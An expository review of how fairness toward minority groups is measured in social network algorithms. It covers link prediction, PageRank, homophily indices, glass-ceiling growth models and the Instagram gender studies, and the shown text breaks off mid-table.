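# Measuring fairness in social network algorithms: metrics, data sets and synthetic networks

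## What is tested: algorithms, groups and network structure

A social network is a set of people and the ties between them, such as friendships, follows, phone calls and co-authored papers. Companies and public bodies run algorithms on these networks to suggest friends, rank people, decide whom to tell first about a health programme, find communities and guess facts about users. Some of these algorithms serve members of small groups worse than members of large ones, and researchers have built metrics and gathered test data to measure the gap. Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy (2022) surveyed research on fairness in social network analysis in *FairSNA* and found no work on fairness in community detection. Such work now exists, but *Fairness in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) still describes fair social network analysis as much less explored than fairness in machine learning generally.

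### Networks and groups

Each person in the network is a node, and a node's degree is the number of its ties. Some ties run both ways, like Facebook friendships. Others have a direction, since one person can follow another without being followed back. A node in a directed network has an in-degree (how many people point to it) and an out-degree (how many it points to). Researchers often ignore direction to keep their models simple. Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, argue against this, because platforms' ranking and recommendation algorithms depend on who points to whom.

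Nodes also have features, such as age, job or interests. A fairness test uses one of these, usually gender or race, as the sensitive attribute and sorts people into groups by it. "Minority" here means only the smaller group, as in *Minorities in networks and algorithms* (Karimi, Oliveira and Strohmaier, 2022), so the term can describe a poor and excluded group or a handful of elite universities.

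### The five tasks

Link prediction scores each pair of people in a network who have no tie. A platform shows the highest-scoring pairs as friend suggestions. The simplest scores count mutual friends. The Jaccard coefficient divides the number of mutual friends by the number of people who are friends with at least one of the two, and the Adamic–Adar index gives less weight to mutual friends who have many friends themselves.

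PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, scores every node in a directed network. A node scores high when many other nodes point to it, especially if those nodes also score high. The score is the share of time a walker would spend at the node if she followed ties at random and occasionally jumped to a random node.

Influence maximization, the choice of seeds, starts from a network, an assumption about how easily news passes along a tie, and a budget of, say, ten people. The algorithm returns the ten who should spread the news to the most others. Saxena and colleagues give the example of HIV awareness programmes, where staff cannot visit everyone at risk and must rely on a few people to pass the message on.

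Community detection algorithms use the ties in a network to divide its nodes into clusters, with many ties inside each cluster and few between them. The input does not specify what the clusters should represent.

Node classification uses the ties, the features of every node, and the correct labels for some of the nodes. It predicts the labels of the rest, such as whether someone will repay a loan. A graph neural network does this in layers. Each layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbours, so after two layers a prediction about you also draws on the features of your friends' friends.

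### How a minority loses out without a label

Most of these algorithms, including PageRank, do not use group labels such as gender in their standard form. The disadvantage comes from the ties in the network, mostly because of three tendencies in how people form them.

*Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) defines homophily as a higher rate of contact between similar people than between dissimilar ones. It finds homophily in marriage, friendship, advice at work and who appears with whom in public, and identifies race and ethnicity as the deepest divide in the United States. In a national sample that Marsden analysed in 1987, only 8% of adults who named at least two confidants named anyone of another race, less than a seventh of what random choice would have produced.

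Preferential attachment is the tendency of new ties to go to people who already have many. Triadic closure is the tendency of two people with a friend in common to become friends themselves. *Strong and Weak Ties* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) gives three reasons for triadic closure: the mutual friend creates occasions for the two to meet, gives them some basis for trusting each other, and has an interest in bringing them together, since having friends who don't know each other is a source of strain. Closure also produces a kind of preferential attachment, even when no one seeks out popular people. A person with many friends has many friends of friends, and in the model of *Local network growth* (2026) her degree grows in proportion to that number.

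In a growing network with homophily, preferential attachment and a 20% minority, eight in ten newcomers belong to the majority and prefer to link to their own group, so majority members collect most of the new ties. Their popularity then attracts later newcomers, including minority newcomers who would otherwise have chosen someone from their own group. Karimi and colleagues report that this hurts the minority most at moderate levels of homophily. When homophily is very strong, the minority's degree recovers because its members link to each other, but little news from the majority reaches them.

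PageRank ranks nodes using these ties. Espín-Noboa and colleagues grew directed networks of 2,000 nodes and found that minorities were mostly under-represented near the top of the ranking when the majority was homophilic. A group missing from the top 5% generally remained under-represented until around the top 80%.

A minority can also gain an advantage if majority members prefer ties to it, because many people then compete for few partners, as *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (2017) reported. *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations* (2026) gives an example from science, where small groups of top-ranked institutions that cite themselves heavily, and that outsiders also cite, gain power as they shrink. The majority's behavior therefore matters a great deal, and a minority can do only so much on its own. *Stronger together?* (2024) shows in a network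 model that a minority below 25% of the network can even lose opportunities when its members link more to each other, however homophilic the majority is.

For triadic closure, some arithmetic helps. Take a network with a 20% minority in which everyone has the same number of friends. Suppose 90% of a majority member's friends are from the majority, and 60% of a minority member's friends are from the minority. (The numbers are invented, but they fit together: both groups count the same number of cross-group ties.) Start at a majority member and walk two steps, to a friend of a friend. The chance of ending at a minority member is

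0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15.

The minority share among her friends of friends is higher than the 10% among her present friends but lower than the 20% in the population. An algorithm that suggested random friends of friends would therefore mix her circle a little, but still underrepresent the minority. Real algorithms rank by the number of mutual friends, and in this network she shares about 1.4 times as many friends with a typical majority stranger as with a typical minority stranger. A short list of top suggestions can easily turn that modest difference into a large one. Studies disagree on whether triadic closure deepens segregation on balance. *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (2018) found that it amplifies homophily, while *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (2022) found that it can reduce segregation when people choose among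 friends of friends without regard to group.

Saxena and colleagues show the scoring problem in a Dutch school class of 17 girls and 9 boys with 63 friendships. They removed about a tenth of the ties at random and tried to recover them with the two mutual-friend scores. The missing friendships between a boy and a girl scored lower than those within a gender. On Adamic–Adar, those among the boys, the smaller group, also scored lower than those among the girls. Six or so missing ties in one classroom are too few to prove much, but Saxena and colleagues also found low scores for ties between communities when they ran nine such methods on many larger networks.

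### Why 68% can mean nothing

To study any of this, researchers have to say how homophilic a network is, and the obvious measure misleads. Suppose again that the minority is 20%, but that people form ties with no regard to group at all. Pick a tie. Each end belongs to the majority with probability 0.8 and to the minority with probability 0.2, so the chance that both ends belong to the same group is

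0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

So 68% of ties in this network join members of the same group, even though nobody prefers either group. Nearly all of these ties are between majority members. A minority member has, on average, four majority friends for every minority friend.

McPherson and colleagues distinguish baseline homophily, which results from group sizes alone, from inbreeding homophily, which is any homophily beyond that baseline. Inbreeding homophily reflects segregated schools and workplaces as well as personal preference. *A Simple Model for Measuring Homophily* (2015), a University at Albany handout, uses the baseline as a test. If two groups make up shares p and q of a network, random mixing predicts that a fraction 2pq of ties will cross between them (0.32 for shares of 0.8 and 0.2). Only a fraction significantly below that is evidence of homophily.

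A common summary number is the external-internal index,

EI = (E − I)/(E + I),

where E is the number of ties between groups and I the number within them. It runs from −1, when every tie stays inside a group, to +1, when every tie crosses. For the random network above it is (0.32 − 0.68)/(0.32 + 0.68) = −0.36. It looks like segregation and is only arithmetic. Bachmann, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Network Inequality through Preferential Attachment, Triadic Closure, and Homophily*, got the same kind of result from simulation: with a 20% minority and neutral preferences, the index came out below zero. The converse mistake is just as easy. As Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, point out, an index of 0 does not mean random mixing. With a 20% minority it means that half of all ties cross between groups, far more than the 32% that chance would give,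 so people are seeking out the other group.

One repair is to count ties against the number of ties that could exist. *Separating Polarization from Noise* (2021) describes an adaptive version of the index that does this. Write σ_AA and σ_BB for the fraction of possible ties that exist inside each group, and σ_AB for the fraction that exist between them. The index is then

(σ_AA + σ_BB − 2σ_AB)/(σ_AA + σ_BB + 2σ_AB).

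Under random mixing, all three fractions are equal and the result is 0, whatever the group sizes. The sign is reversed, so positive values now mean homophily. Sajjadi, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi (2024) show in *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* that the baseline depends on differences in activity as well as group size. If minority members each had twice as many ties as majority members, chance alone would put 56% of ties within groups instead of 68%.

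### Fair to groups or fair to individuals

Group fairness metrics compare an average across groups. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data*, write the general form as |U(group 1) − U(group 2)|, where U can be any statistic. The difference is the statistical parity gap if U is the rate of positive predictions, and the equal opportunity gap if U is that rate among people whose true label is positive.

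Statistical parity and equal opportunity can give different results. In a hypothetical population, half of the 800 majority members and a quarter of the 200 minority members would repay a loan. In both groups, a classifier approves 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't. It therefore approves 45% of the majority and 27.5% of the minority, so the statistical parity gap is 17.5 percentage points while the equal opportunity gap is zero. Whether the classifier is fair depends on a value judgment about the difference in repayment rates.

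Individual fairness asks instead that similar people get similar results. Formally, for any two nodes a and b,

D′(f(a), f(b)) ≤ L · D(a, b),

where D measures how different the two people are, D′ how different their results are, and L is a constant that sets how strict the rule is. This catches abuses that group averages miss. Zhang and colleagues describe a classifier that approves qualified people in one group and random people in the other, at equal rates: it passes a test of parity, yet it treats equally qualified people very differently.

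Individual fairness requires that similar people be treated similarly, but there is no agreed way to measure how similar two people are, and choosing a measure is especially difficult on a network. Some researchers compute similarity from shared neighbours. In a homophilic network, however, two equally qualified people from different groups will have few neighbours in common, so they count as dissimilar and the rule permits treating them differently, even though one might want to forbid this. Most studies use group metrics, which need only the group labels.

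### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark for a trained model has four parts, and changing any one of them can change which method looks fair.

The data are a network with group labels and, for classification, true answers. The split divides the data into a part the model learns from, a part the researcher uses to compare versions of the model (the validation set), and a part that stays hidden until the final test. The researcher hides some people's answers for node classification and some of the ties for link prediction. The metrics are numbers computed on the hidden part, usually one for accuracy and one for fairness.

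The fourth part, the rule for choosing which trained model to report, gets less attention. A neural network passes over its training data many times, and each pass produces a slightly different model. For example, a model might be 70% accurate on the validation set with a gap of 9 points after 80 passes, and 69% accurate with a gap of 3 points after 120. A researcher who picks by accuracy would report the first, while one who accepts a small loss of accuracy for fairness would report the second. If two papers use different rules, the differences between their results reflect the rules as much as the methods. PageRank isn't trained, so it needs only a network and a metric, without a data split or selection rule.

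Fairness measurements are noisier for small groups. In a network of 1,000 people with a 20% minority, a test set containing a quarter of the nodes has about 50 minority members. If half of them have a positive true label, the minority's true positive rate is calculated from only 25 people, and one changed prediction can move the equal opportunity gap by 4 percentage points. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) found that in small subgroups, standard metrics often flag violations that are essentially noise, and proposed statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group.

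### Why a network is not a table

Much of the research on fairness in machine learning assumes a table in which each row is a separate person, drawn independently from the same population. Zhang and colleagues stress that neither part of this assumption holds for people in a network. You can infer something about a person's friends from what you know about her, and people differ in how they connect.

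Because of this, the simplest remedy, deleting the column with the sensitive attribute, does not work. In the invented network described earlier, 60% of a minority member's friends belong to the minority, compared with 10% of a majority member's. A randomly chosen person has a 20% chance of belonging to the minority. If one randomly chosen friend of hers belongs to it, the chance rises to 60%. If a second random friend does too, it rises to 90%, provided that her friends' groups are independent of each other once her own is known. A graph neural network combines neighbours' features at every layer, so it can recover much of the deleted information from a person's neighbours.

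The unit of the test can also be a pair of people. A friend suggestion concerns two people, so researchers have to compare types of pair. With two groups there are three types (minority with minority, majority with majority, and mixed), or four if direction matters. Networks are also harder to sample than tables. A random half of a table's rows has roughly the same averages as the whole table, but a random half of the people in a network keeps only about a quarter of the ties, because a tie survives only if both people are kept. Karimi and colleagues report that how well a sample preserves people's positions depends on the sampling method, the group sizes and the level of homophily, so sampling alone can make one group look more or less central than it is.

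The algorithm may also change the network it is tested on. People accept friend suggestions, the new ties enter the network, and the next suggestions are based on the changed network, so a test on one snapshot misses this feedback loop. Ferrara describes how the loop makes popular people more central while minority or peripheral groups stay isolated.

Even a large real network is a single case, with one minority share and one level of homophily, and there is usually only one snapshot of it. Researchers can't rerun a school or a platform with a larger minority to see what would change. To vary one condition at a time, they have to generate synthetic networks from rules. Espín-Noboa and colleagues, for example, generated ten networks for every combination of settings.

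## Growth models with a minority group, 2015 to 2018

Three growth models published between 2015 and 2018 combine preferential attachment and homophily in a network that people join one at a time. Researchers built them to find out whether the way networks grow could partly explain why so few women reach the top of fields like computer science. Researchers could adjust the size of the minority and the strength of homophily, so the models became the first test beds for networks with a minority.

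### Biased preferential attachment

In *Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks*, Avin, Mathieu and colleagues (2015) colour the minority red and the majority blue. Their biased preferential attachment model has three parameters: the number of nodes n, the probability r that a new node is red (at most one half), and the probability ρ that a proposed tie between nodes of different colours is accepted. The model can start from one red node tied to one blue node. Each step runs as follows:

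1. A newcomer arrives, red with probability r and blue otherwise.
2. She picks an existing node with probability proportional to its degree.
3. If the two have the same colour, the tie forms. If they differ, it forms with probability ρ, and otherwise she goes back to step 2.

So ρ runs opposite to homophily: at ρ = 1 colour makes no difference, and at ρ = 0 the colours never mix.

Avin and colleagues illustrate the model with PhD students choosing supervisors. The bias puts female professors at a disadvantage, even though it applies equally to both sexes and every student eventually finds a supervisor. Professors of both sexes miss out on the same fraction of potential applicants of the opposite sex, but because most applicants are men, female professors lose more students. Later students prefer supervisors who already have many students, so the disadvantage grows.

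The long-run share of tie ends that belong to red nodes, α, solves

2α = r + r·α/(α + ρ(1 − α)) + (1 − r)·ρα/(ρα + 1 − α).

Each new tie has two ends. The newcomer's end is red with probability r, and the other two terms are the chances that a red or a blue newcomer attaches to a red node. With 30% red newcomers and ρ = 0.7, α is about 0.277. Red nodes then have 1.85 ties on average and blue nodes 2.07. The starting network has no effect on this limit.

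### Power inequality and the glass ceiling

Avin and colleagues defined three measures with the model, each a limit as the network grows. Power inequality means that the minority's average degree divided by the majority's stays below some constant smaller than 1.

A glass ceiling concerns the nodes with the highest degrees. The tail version requires a degree threshold k that rises as the network grows, with the number of blue (majority) nodes above it going to infinity and the ratio of red (minority) to blue nodes above it going to zero. The first condition keeps the result from depending on a few high-degree nodes. The moment version compares the average squared degree of the two groups, which gives extra weight to high-degree nodes. If the minority's average divided by the majority's goes to zero, the glass ceiling is "strong".

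In the paper's example network of ten people, the six blue nodes have degrees 8, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 3, and the four red nodes have degrees 7, 5, 3 and 3.

- Power: the averages are 4.5 for red and 5 for blue, a ratio of 0.9.
- Tail, at k = 4: two red nodes and four blue ones reach the threshold, a ratio of 0.5.
- Moment: the average squared degrees are 23 and 28.7, a ratio of 0.8.

None of these numbers is a verdict by itself, since the definitions ask where the ratios go as the network grows.

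Avin and colleagues proved that the model produces power inequality and both kinds of glass ceiling for every r strictly between 0 and ½ and every ρ strictly between 0 and 1, so even very mild homophily is enough. The proof uses the fact that, in each group, the fraction of nodes with degree k falls off as k^−β for large k, where a larger β means fewer very popular nodes. The minority's β is always above 3, so its average squared degree converges as the network grows, while the majority's β is always below 3, so its average squared degree grows without limit. The moment ratio therefore goes to zero.

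The glass ceiling disappears if the groups are equal in size, if there is no homophily, or if homophily is total, in which case each colour forms a separate network. Without preferential attachment, the theorem rules out only the strong version of the glass ceiling.

The ratio of red to blue nodes goes to zero slowly as degree rises. For r = 0.3 and ρ = 0.7, the formulas give exponents of about 3.18 for red and 2.94 for blue, so a tenfold rise in degree cuts the ratio by a little over 40%. In a simulated network of a million nodes, the fitted exponents were 3.07 and 2.86. A network of realistic size would still have many red nodes among its high-degree nodes.

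As real-world evidence, Avin and colleagues extracted a network of students and mentors from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. It has 434,232 authors, 21% of them women. Women average 1.48 ties and men 1.87. Among people with at least two ties, who are mostly researchers with students of their own, the share of women drops below 15%. The network has 101,607 ties between men and women, compared with 127,963 predicted from group sizes alone and 110,777 when the prediction also accounts for women having fewer ties. This adjustment removes about two thirds of the shortfall, which weakens the evidence for homophily. The women's exponent, 2.91, is higher than the men's, 2.58, as the theory requires, but both are below 3, whereas the model predicts a minority exponent above 3.

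### The homophilic Barabási–Albert model

Barabási and Albert's 1999 model is the standard one for preferential attachment, and Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, added homophily to it. Their version has five parameters:

- N, the final number of nodes;
- m, the number of ties each newcomer forms;
- f, the minority's share of the nodes;
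- h_aa, the homophily of the minority, from 0 to 1;
- h_bb, the homophily of the majority, from 0 to 1.

The weight a minority newcomer gives to majority nodes is 1 − h_aa, and the weight a majority newcomer gives to minority nodes is 1 − h_bb. Often both groups have the same value, h. Then h = 0.5 means people have no preference between the groups, h = 1 means they link only within their own group, and h = 0 means they link only outside it.

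A newcomer j chooses node i with probability

Π_i = h_ij k_i / Σ_l h_lj k_l,

where k_i is the degree of node i, h_ij is the homophily weight between i and j, and the sum runs over all existing nodes. In words, the probability is homophily times degree, divided by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose h = 0.8 and a newcomer can link to either a majority node of degree 10 or a minority node of degree 4. For a minority newcomer, the majority node has weight 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 and the minority node has weight 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the newcomer picks the minority node with probability 3.2/5.2, or 62%. For a majority newcomer, the weights are 8.0 and 0.8, so the newcomer picks the majority node 91% of the time. The majority newcomer is more likely to link within its own group because the majority node also has the higher degree.

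For m = 1 and h of at least 0.5, this is the same growth rule as Avin and colleagues', with ρ = (1 − h)/h, so an h of 0.8 corresponds to a ρ of 0.25. Karimi and colleagues added heterophily, separate values of h for the two groups, and more than one tie per newcomer.

They also derived that a node's degree grows as a power of the network's size, with an exponent that depends on f and h. The table shows the results of their equations for a 20% minority.

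| h | Minority's share of all tie ends | Growth in a minority node's degree while the network grows 100-fold | The same for a majority node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | ×40 | ×2.5 |
| 0.2 | 41% | ×32 | ×4.4 |
| 0.5 | 20% | ×10 | ×10 |
| 0.8 | 16% | ×5.8 | ×11 |
| 0.9 | 17% | ×7.2 | ×11 |
| 1 | 20% | ×10 | ×10 |

Compared with h = 0.5, the minority has a larger share of ties when h is below 0.5 and a smaller share when h is between 0.5 and 1, but the gain can be much larger than the loss. Complete heterophily more than doubles the minority's share, because every tie then has one end in each group. Homophily reduces it by at most a fifth, near h = 0.8. Homophily barely affects the majority, since its members were already competing mostly with each other.

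Smaller minorities lose a larger fraction of their proportional share. At h = 0.8, the same equations give 3.2% of the tie ends to a 5% minority and 38% to a 40% minority.

Karimi and colleagues' main measure is the minority's share of the top d% of nodes by degree. The ranking is proportionate if this share equals the minority's share of the whole network. In simulated networks of 5,000 nodes, the minority was under-represented when the homophily parameter h was between 0.5 and 1, most of all when d was small. Its share was proportionate at exactly h = 0.5 and exactly h = 1, so a measure based on degree does not detect the complete segregation that occurs at h = 1.

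They then checked the model against four real networks, treating all ties as undirected. To do this, they had to estimate homophily, h, separately for each group, because a single number may not show that the groups differ. If a 20% minority has a homophily of 0.1 and the majority 0.7, the usual index, assortativity, is near zero, as it would be if nobody had a preference.

| Network | Nodes | Minority | Estimated homophily (minority, majority) | Minority in the top ranks |
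|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual contacts, Brazil | 16,730 | Sex workers, 40% | 0, 0 | Over-represented |
| Online dating | 29,341 | Smaller of two groups, 44% | 0.2, 0.17 | Over-represented |
| Computer science collaborations | 280,200 | Women, 22% | 0.57, 0.56 | Close to proportionate |
| Physics citations | 1,853 | Classical statistical mechanics, 37% | 0.8, 1.0 | Strongly under-represented |

Synthetic networks grown with the estimated values mostly reproduced the real shares to within the model's random variation. This is a fair test because the values were estimated from counts of ties within groups, while the comparison was about which group's members rank highest. But only one of the four networks has strong homophily, and its "minority" is a topic in physics, not a group of people. The preprint, *Visibility of minorities in social networks*, reverses the published version's labels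 for sex workers and buyers in the Brazilian data.

Other researchers soon used the model. *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks* (2017) used it, with two ties per newcomer, to study how people misjudge how common their own views are. *Simulating systematic bias in attributed social networks* (2020) grew ten networks of 10,000 nodes for each setting and introduced systematic errors to measure how they changed the minority's share of the top ranks.

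### Organic growth and growth by recommendation

Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau (2018), in *Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks*, added an algorithm, which neither of the previous models has. They started from a model of organic growth, meaning growth without recommendations. It has three parameters. Two of them, r and ρ, mean the same as in Avin and colleagues' model, and the third, η, is the probability of choosing someone without regard to popularity. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), a blog summary of the research, gives the steps.

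1. A newcomer arrives, red with probability r (less than one half) and blue otherwise.
2. With probability η, she picks an existing person at random. With probability 1 − η, she picks a person at random and copies one of that person's ties.
3. If the person she has landed on is of her own colour, the tie forms. Otherwise it forms with probability ρ, and if it doesn't, she repeats step 2.

Copying produces preferential attachment. If 50 people follow Anna and 5 follow Ben, a tie copied by a newcomer is ten times as likely to lead to Anna as to Ben. The newcomer doesn't need to know how popular either of them is.

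The recommendation model adds one parameter, ζ. A tie forms by the organic rule with probability ζ and through a recommendation with probability 1 − ζ. The model finds the recommendation by walking two random steps along existing ties, to a friend of a friend. Acceptance again depends on colour. In The Morning Paper's account, the newcomer receives the recommendation. The slides in *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks* (Stoica, 2023) show someone already in the network receiving it, which seems closer to how platforms use such algorithms.

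Stoica and colleagues proved that the minority's share of ties settles below r under organic growth and at a still lower value with recommendations. Recommendations also move the degree exponents of the two groups further apart. The algorithm therefore widens a gap that homophily had already created. The proof covers only the two-step walk. *Inequality in graph algorithms* (Stoica, 2020) reports that the team tested the Adamic–Adar index on data but did not extend the proof to it.

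This theorem assumes that both groups are equally homophilic. Stoica's 2023 slides show that the whole ordering reverses if the minority is much more homophilic than the majority, so the minority gets the advantage and recommendations increase it.

### The Instagram study

The data came from Instagram before it introduced "suggested accounts". Martineau (2018) reports a sample of about 550,000 users, 54% of them women, in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, Columbia University's news report on the study. The ties are likes and comments on photos. Women are the majority, so with equal homophily they should have had the advantage.

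Women made up only 48% of the users with at least ten connections. Stoica and colleagues attributed this to unequal homophily. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on a man's photo as on a woman's, while women favoured other women by a factor of only 1.1. According to The Morning Paper, the difference persisted after controlling for how much people posted. Even factors this small can have a noticeable effect. If they are entered as preferences in Karimi and colleagues' equations, with 54% women, the ratio of women to men falls by about a quarter with each hundredfold rise in degree.

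The team then computed which users two recommendation algorithms would suggest on this network, and how often. Among users whom the algorithms would recommend at least ten times, women's share was 36% with Adamic–Adar and 30% with the two-step walk. Among the top 0.1%, it was 26% and 28%. Women's share of the top 0.1% before recommendations is less clear. Martineau puts it at 54%, but Stoica's slides show women's share falling steadily as accounts get more popular. Martineau's figure may be a mistake, since 54% is also women's share of the whole sample.

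The recommendations were calculated on a snapshot of the network, and no users saw them. The study therefore shows what the algorithms would have offered, but not how users would have responded.

Pignolet, Schmid and Seelisch (2024), in *Gender-specific homophily on Instagram and implications on information spread*, collected their data with a crawl that began at the account of Instagram's founder and spread through lists of followers. For each photo, the crawl kept at most five likes or comments, chosen at random, so a photo with a million likes counted for no more than a photo with five. A person's degree in these data therefore depends heavily on how many photos they posted. The team guessed gender from first names, keeping only names that belonged to one sex at least 95% of the time, and a small manual check found the guesses 97% accurate. Pignolet and colleagues report that this labelled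 92,935 users, 38% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with a sample of 550,000.

Pignolet and colleagues, however, reanalysed 844,661 interactions from the same crawl and found that women were the more homophilic sex. Women interacted with each other more than twice as often as with men, while men had only a slight preference for men. They calculated the external-internal index for each sex without correcting for group size. Since 55% of the people who reacted to posts were women, the index somewhat overstates women's homophily.

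The two studies also counted reactions in different directions, which may explain more of the conflict. Stoica and colleagues looked at whose photos each person likes, while Pignolet and colleagues looked at who reacts to each person's photos. In an invented example that roughly follows the pattern Pignolet and colleagues report, women's photos get 200 reactions from women and 100 from men, and men's photos get 150 from each. Counted by poster, only women look homophilic, with a ratio of same-gender to other-gender reactions of 2, against 1 for men. Counted by the person reacting, men look more homophilic, because they give 150 reactions to men and 100 to women, a ratio of 1.5, while women give 200 to women and 150 to men, a ratio of 1.33.

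Both findings could therefore be right. The choice of the person who reacts seems more relevant to explaining who becomes popular, which favours Stoica and colleagues' reading. Still, Saxena and colleagues overstate men's homophily on Instagram by calling it "much stronger". A factor of 1.2 against 1.1 is a modest difference, and the sample grew outward from one man's account.

### What the models leave out

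All three models have two groups with fixed labels, and all members of a group behave alike. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that everyone in their model is equally active, and they show that a minority can improve its ranking if its members form more ties than the majority's members do. The models need an extension to represent people with several relevant traits, such as gender and race. Ties in the homophilic Barabási–Albert model also have no direction, though later models such as *A Directed, Bi-Populated Preferential Attachment Model* (2021) add it.

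The minority also arrives at a constant rate, and this may be the most serious problem for comparisons with real data. Under preferential attachment, early arrivals have more ties. In the neutral case, someone who joined when the network was a quarter of its present size has, on average, twice the ties she started with. The share of women in the DBLP network rose over the years, so women there joined later on average and would have fewer ties than men even if gender had no effect on who forms ties with whom. Avin and colleagues mention this kind of explanation for citation gaps in science, where few senior researchers are women. A researcher who fits a growth model to such a network and ignores arrival dates will attribute some of the effect of seniority to homophily.

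In these models, ties never end and no one leaves. Avin and colleagues considered letting people leave, with the minority leaving faster, to represent women who quit or slow down their careers. Some versions produced a glass ceiling and others did not, so leaving out departures could make a glass ceiling either more or less likely to appear in the models.

For testing algorithms, the most important feature these models lack is clustering. In Avin and colleagues' model, every newcomer adds exactly one tie, so a network that starts from a single pair never contains a triangle, and no two people can have more than one friend in common. An algorithm that suggests friends by counting mutual friends can therefore barely distinguish between candidates. The homophilic Barabási–Albert model produces some triangles when m is 2 or more, but they become rare as the network grows, whereas real friendship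 networks have many. Later generators add triadic closure for this reason.

A model can closely match a real network's degree distribution even if the network grew in a different way. Karimi and colleagues point out that the exponent of the minority's degree distribution falls and then rises as homophily increases, so two levels of homophily can produce the same exponent. To tell them apart, a researcher also has to count the ties within and between groups.

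## Measures of minority visibility in rankings, 2018 to 2022

In 2018, Karimi and colleagues ranked people by their number of ties and measured the minority's share of the top ranks. Search engines and platforms use algorithms such as PageRank, which take into account more of the network than a person's own ties. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers developed several measures of how visible a minority is in the results of such algorithms, and the same ranking can count as fair under one measure and unfair under another.

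### A group's share of PageRank

In the standard version of PageRank, the random walker follows a tie with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps, so in a network of n people the score of person i is

p_i = 0.15/n + 0.85 Σ_j p_j/out_j,

where the sum runs over everyone who points to i, and out_j is the out-degree of person j. The scores add up to 1. Someone with a score of 0.04 who follows four people passes 0.0085 to each of them. Even a person nobody follows has a score of 0.15/n.

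Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PageRank*, call the result φ-fair if the members of a protected group together hold a fraction φ of all PageRank. Whoever applies the test chooses φ. The usual choice is the group's share of the population, but a quota could set it higher. With that usual choice, they tested four real networks:

| Network | Nodes | Protected group | Share of nodes | Share of PageRank |
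|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political books bought together | 92 | Left-leaning | 47% | 46% |
| Links between political blogs | 1,222 | Left-leaning | 48% | 33% |
| Computer science co-authors | 13,015 | Women | 17% | 16% |
| Political retweets on Twitter | 18,470 | Left-leaning | 61% | 57% |

Only the blogs show a large gap. A simple balance helps to explain why. Let r be a group's share of the people and s its share of PageRank. Let a be the chance that a step from inside the group stays inside, and c the chance that a step from outside lands inside. Then

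s = 0.15r + 0.85[as + c(1 − s)].

If the group has no links to or from the rest of the network, a is 1, c is 0, and s equals r, so total segregation is φ-fair. The books come close to this case, since ties between left and right books occur at only about 6% of the rate expected by chance.

In the blog network, Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues found that left-leaning blogs linked across the divide at 28% of the chance rate and right-leaning blogs at under 4%, so PageRank shifted from left to right. Putting these rates into the balance gives the left about 30% of PageRank, close to the 33% in the table. But Espín-Noboa and colleagues, using what appears to be the same blog data, counted almost as many links from left to right (4.1% of all links) as from right to left (4.7%), which would give the left about half of all PageRank. Unless the two teams cleaned the data very differently, one of them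 has probably made an error, and the clearest case of unfairness among the four networks depends on which team is right.

To find when PageRank is unfair, Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues grew synthetic networks with a version of Avin and colleagues' biased preferential attachment model. When both groups were equally homophilic, PageRank was almost fair, with a very slight loss for the minority. When both were heterophilic, the minority gained PageRank from the majority, especially if the minority was small. They then kept one group neutral and varied the other. The varied group retained its PageRank when it was homophilic and lost PageRank to the neutral group when it was heterophilic.

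A group can receive a fair share of the total PageRank score even when personalized scores heavily favor one side. In personalized PageRank, every jump returns the random walk to the same starting node, so the scores measure how close other nodes are to it, and recommenders can use them to suggest contacts. When the walk started from a left-leaning book, left-leaning books usually received 80% to 100% of the score, excluding the part due to the jumps. When it started from a right-leaning book, they usually received 0% to 20%. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter standard that requires every node's personalized scores to be φ-fair. They proved that this holds exactly when each node passes a fraction φ of its own score to the protected group. In their synthetic networks, ordinary PageRank met both standards only when the groups were neutral and equal in size.

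The total is also a poor guide to the top of the ranking. Women have 16% of PageRank in the co-author network, close to their share of the authors, but the highest-ranked woman is in 22nd place. If gender had nothing to do with rank, the chance of finding no woman in the first 21 places would be about 2%. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues then raised φ to 0.3 with two corrections that are equally φ-fair but put different numbers of women in the top ten. The first changed where the walker jumps, while keeping the scores as close as possible to the originals, and put one woman in the top ten. The second made every author pass 30% of their score to women and put five there.

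### Gini coefficient and mean error

Espín-Noboa and colleagues measured the order of the ranking as well as the scores. They use "inequality" for differences between individuals and "inequity" for differences between groups.

Inequality is the Gini coefficient of the scores, which economists use for incomes. With the n scores sorted from lowest to highest, it is

Gini = Σ_i (2i − n − 1)x_i / (n Σ_i x_i).

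The Gini coefficient is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when one person has nearly all of the total score. Espín-Noboa and colleagues call values below 0.3 low and values of 0.6 or more high.

To measure inequity, they subtract the minority's share of the population from its share of the top k%. They average this difference over every depth k to get the mean error (ME). A positive ME means the minority is over-represented. They count a ranking as fair if ME lies between −0.05 and 0.05, a tolerance they acknowledge is arbitrary.

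Here is an invented ranking of ten people, two of them from the minority, so the target share is 0.2.

| Rank | Group | PageRank | Minority share down to this rank | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority | 0.24 | 0 | −0.200 |
| 2 | Minority | 0.17 | 0.500 | +0.300 |
| 3 | Majority | 0.14 | 0.333 | +0.133 |
| 4 | Majority | 0.11 | 0.250 | +0.050 |
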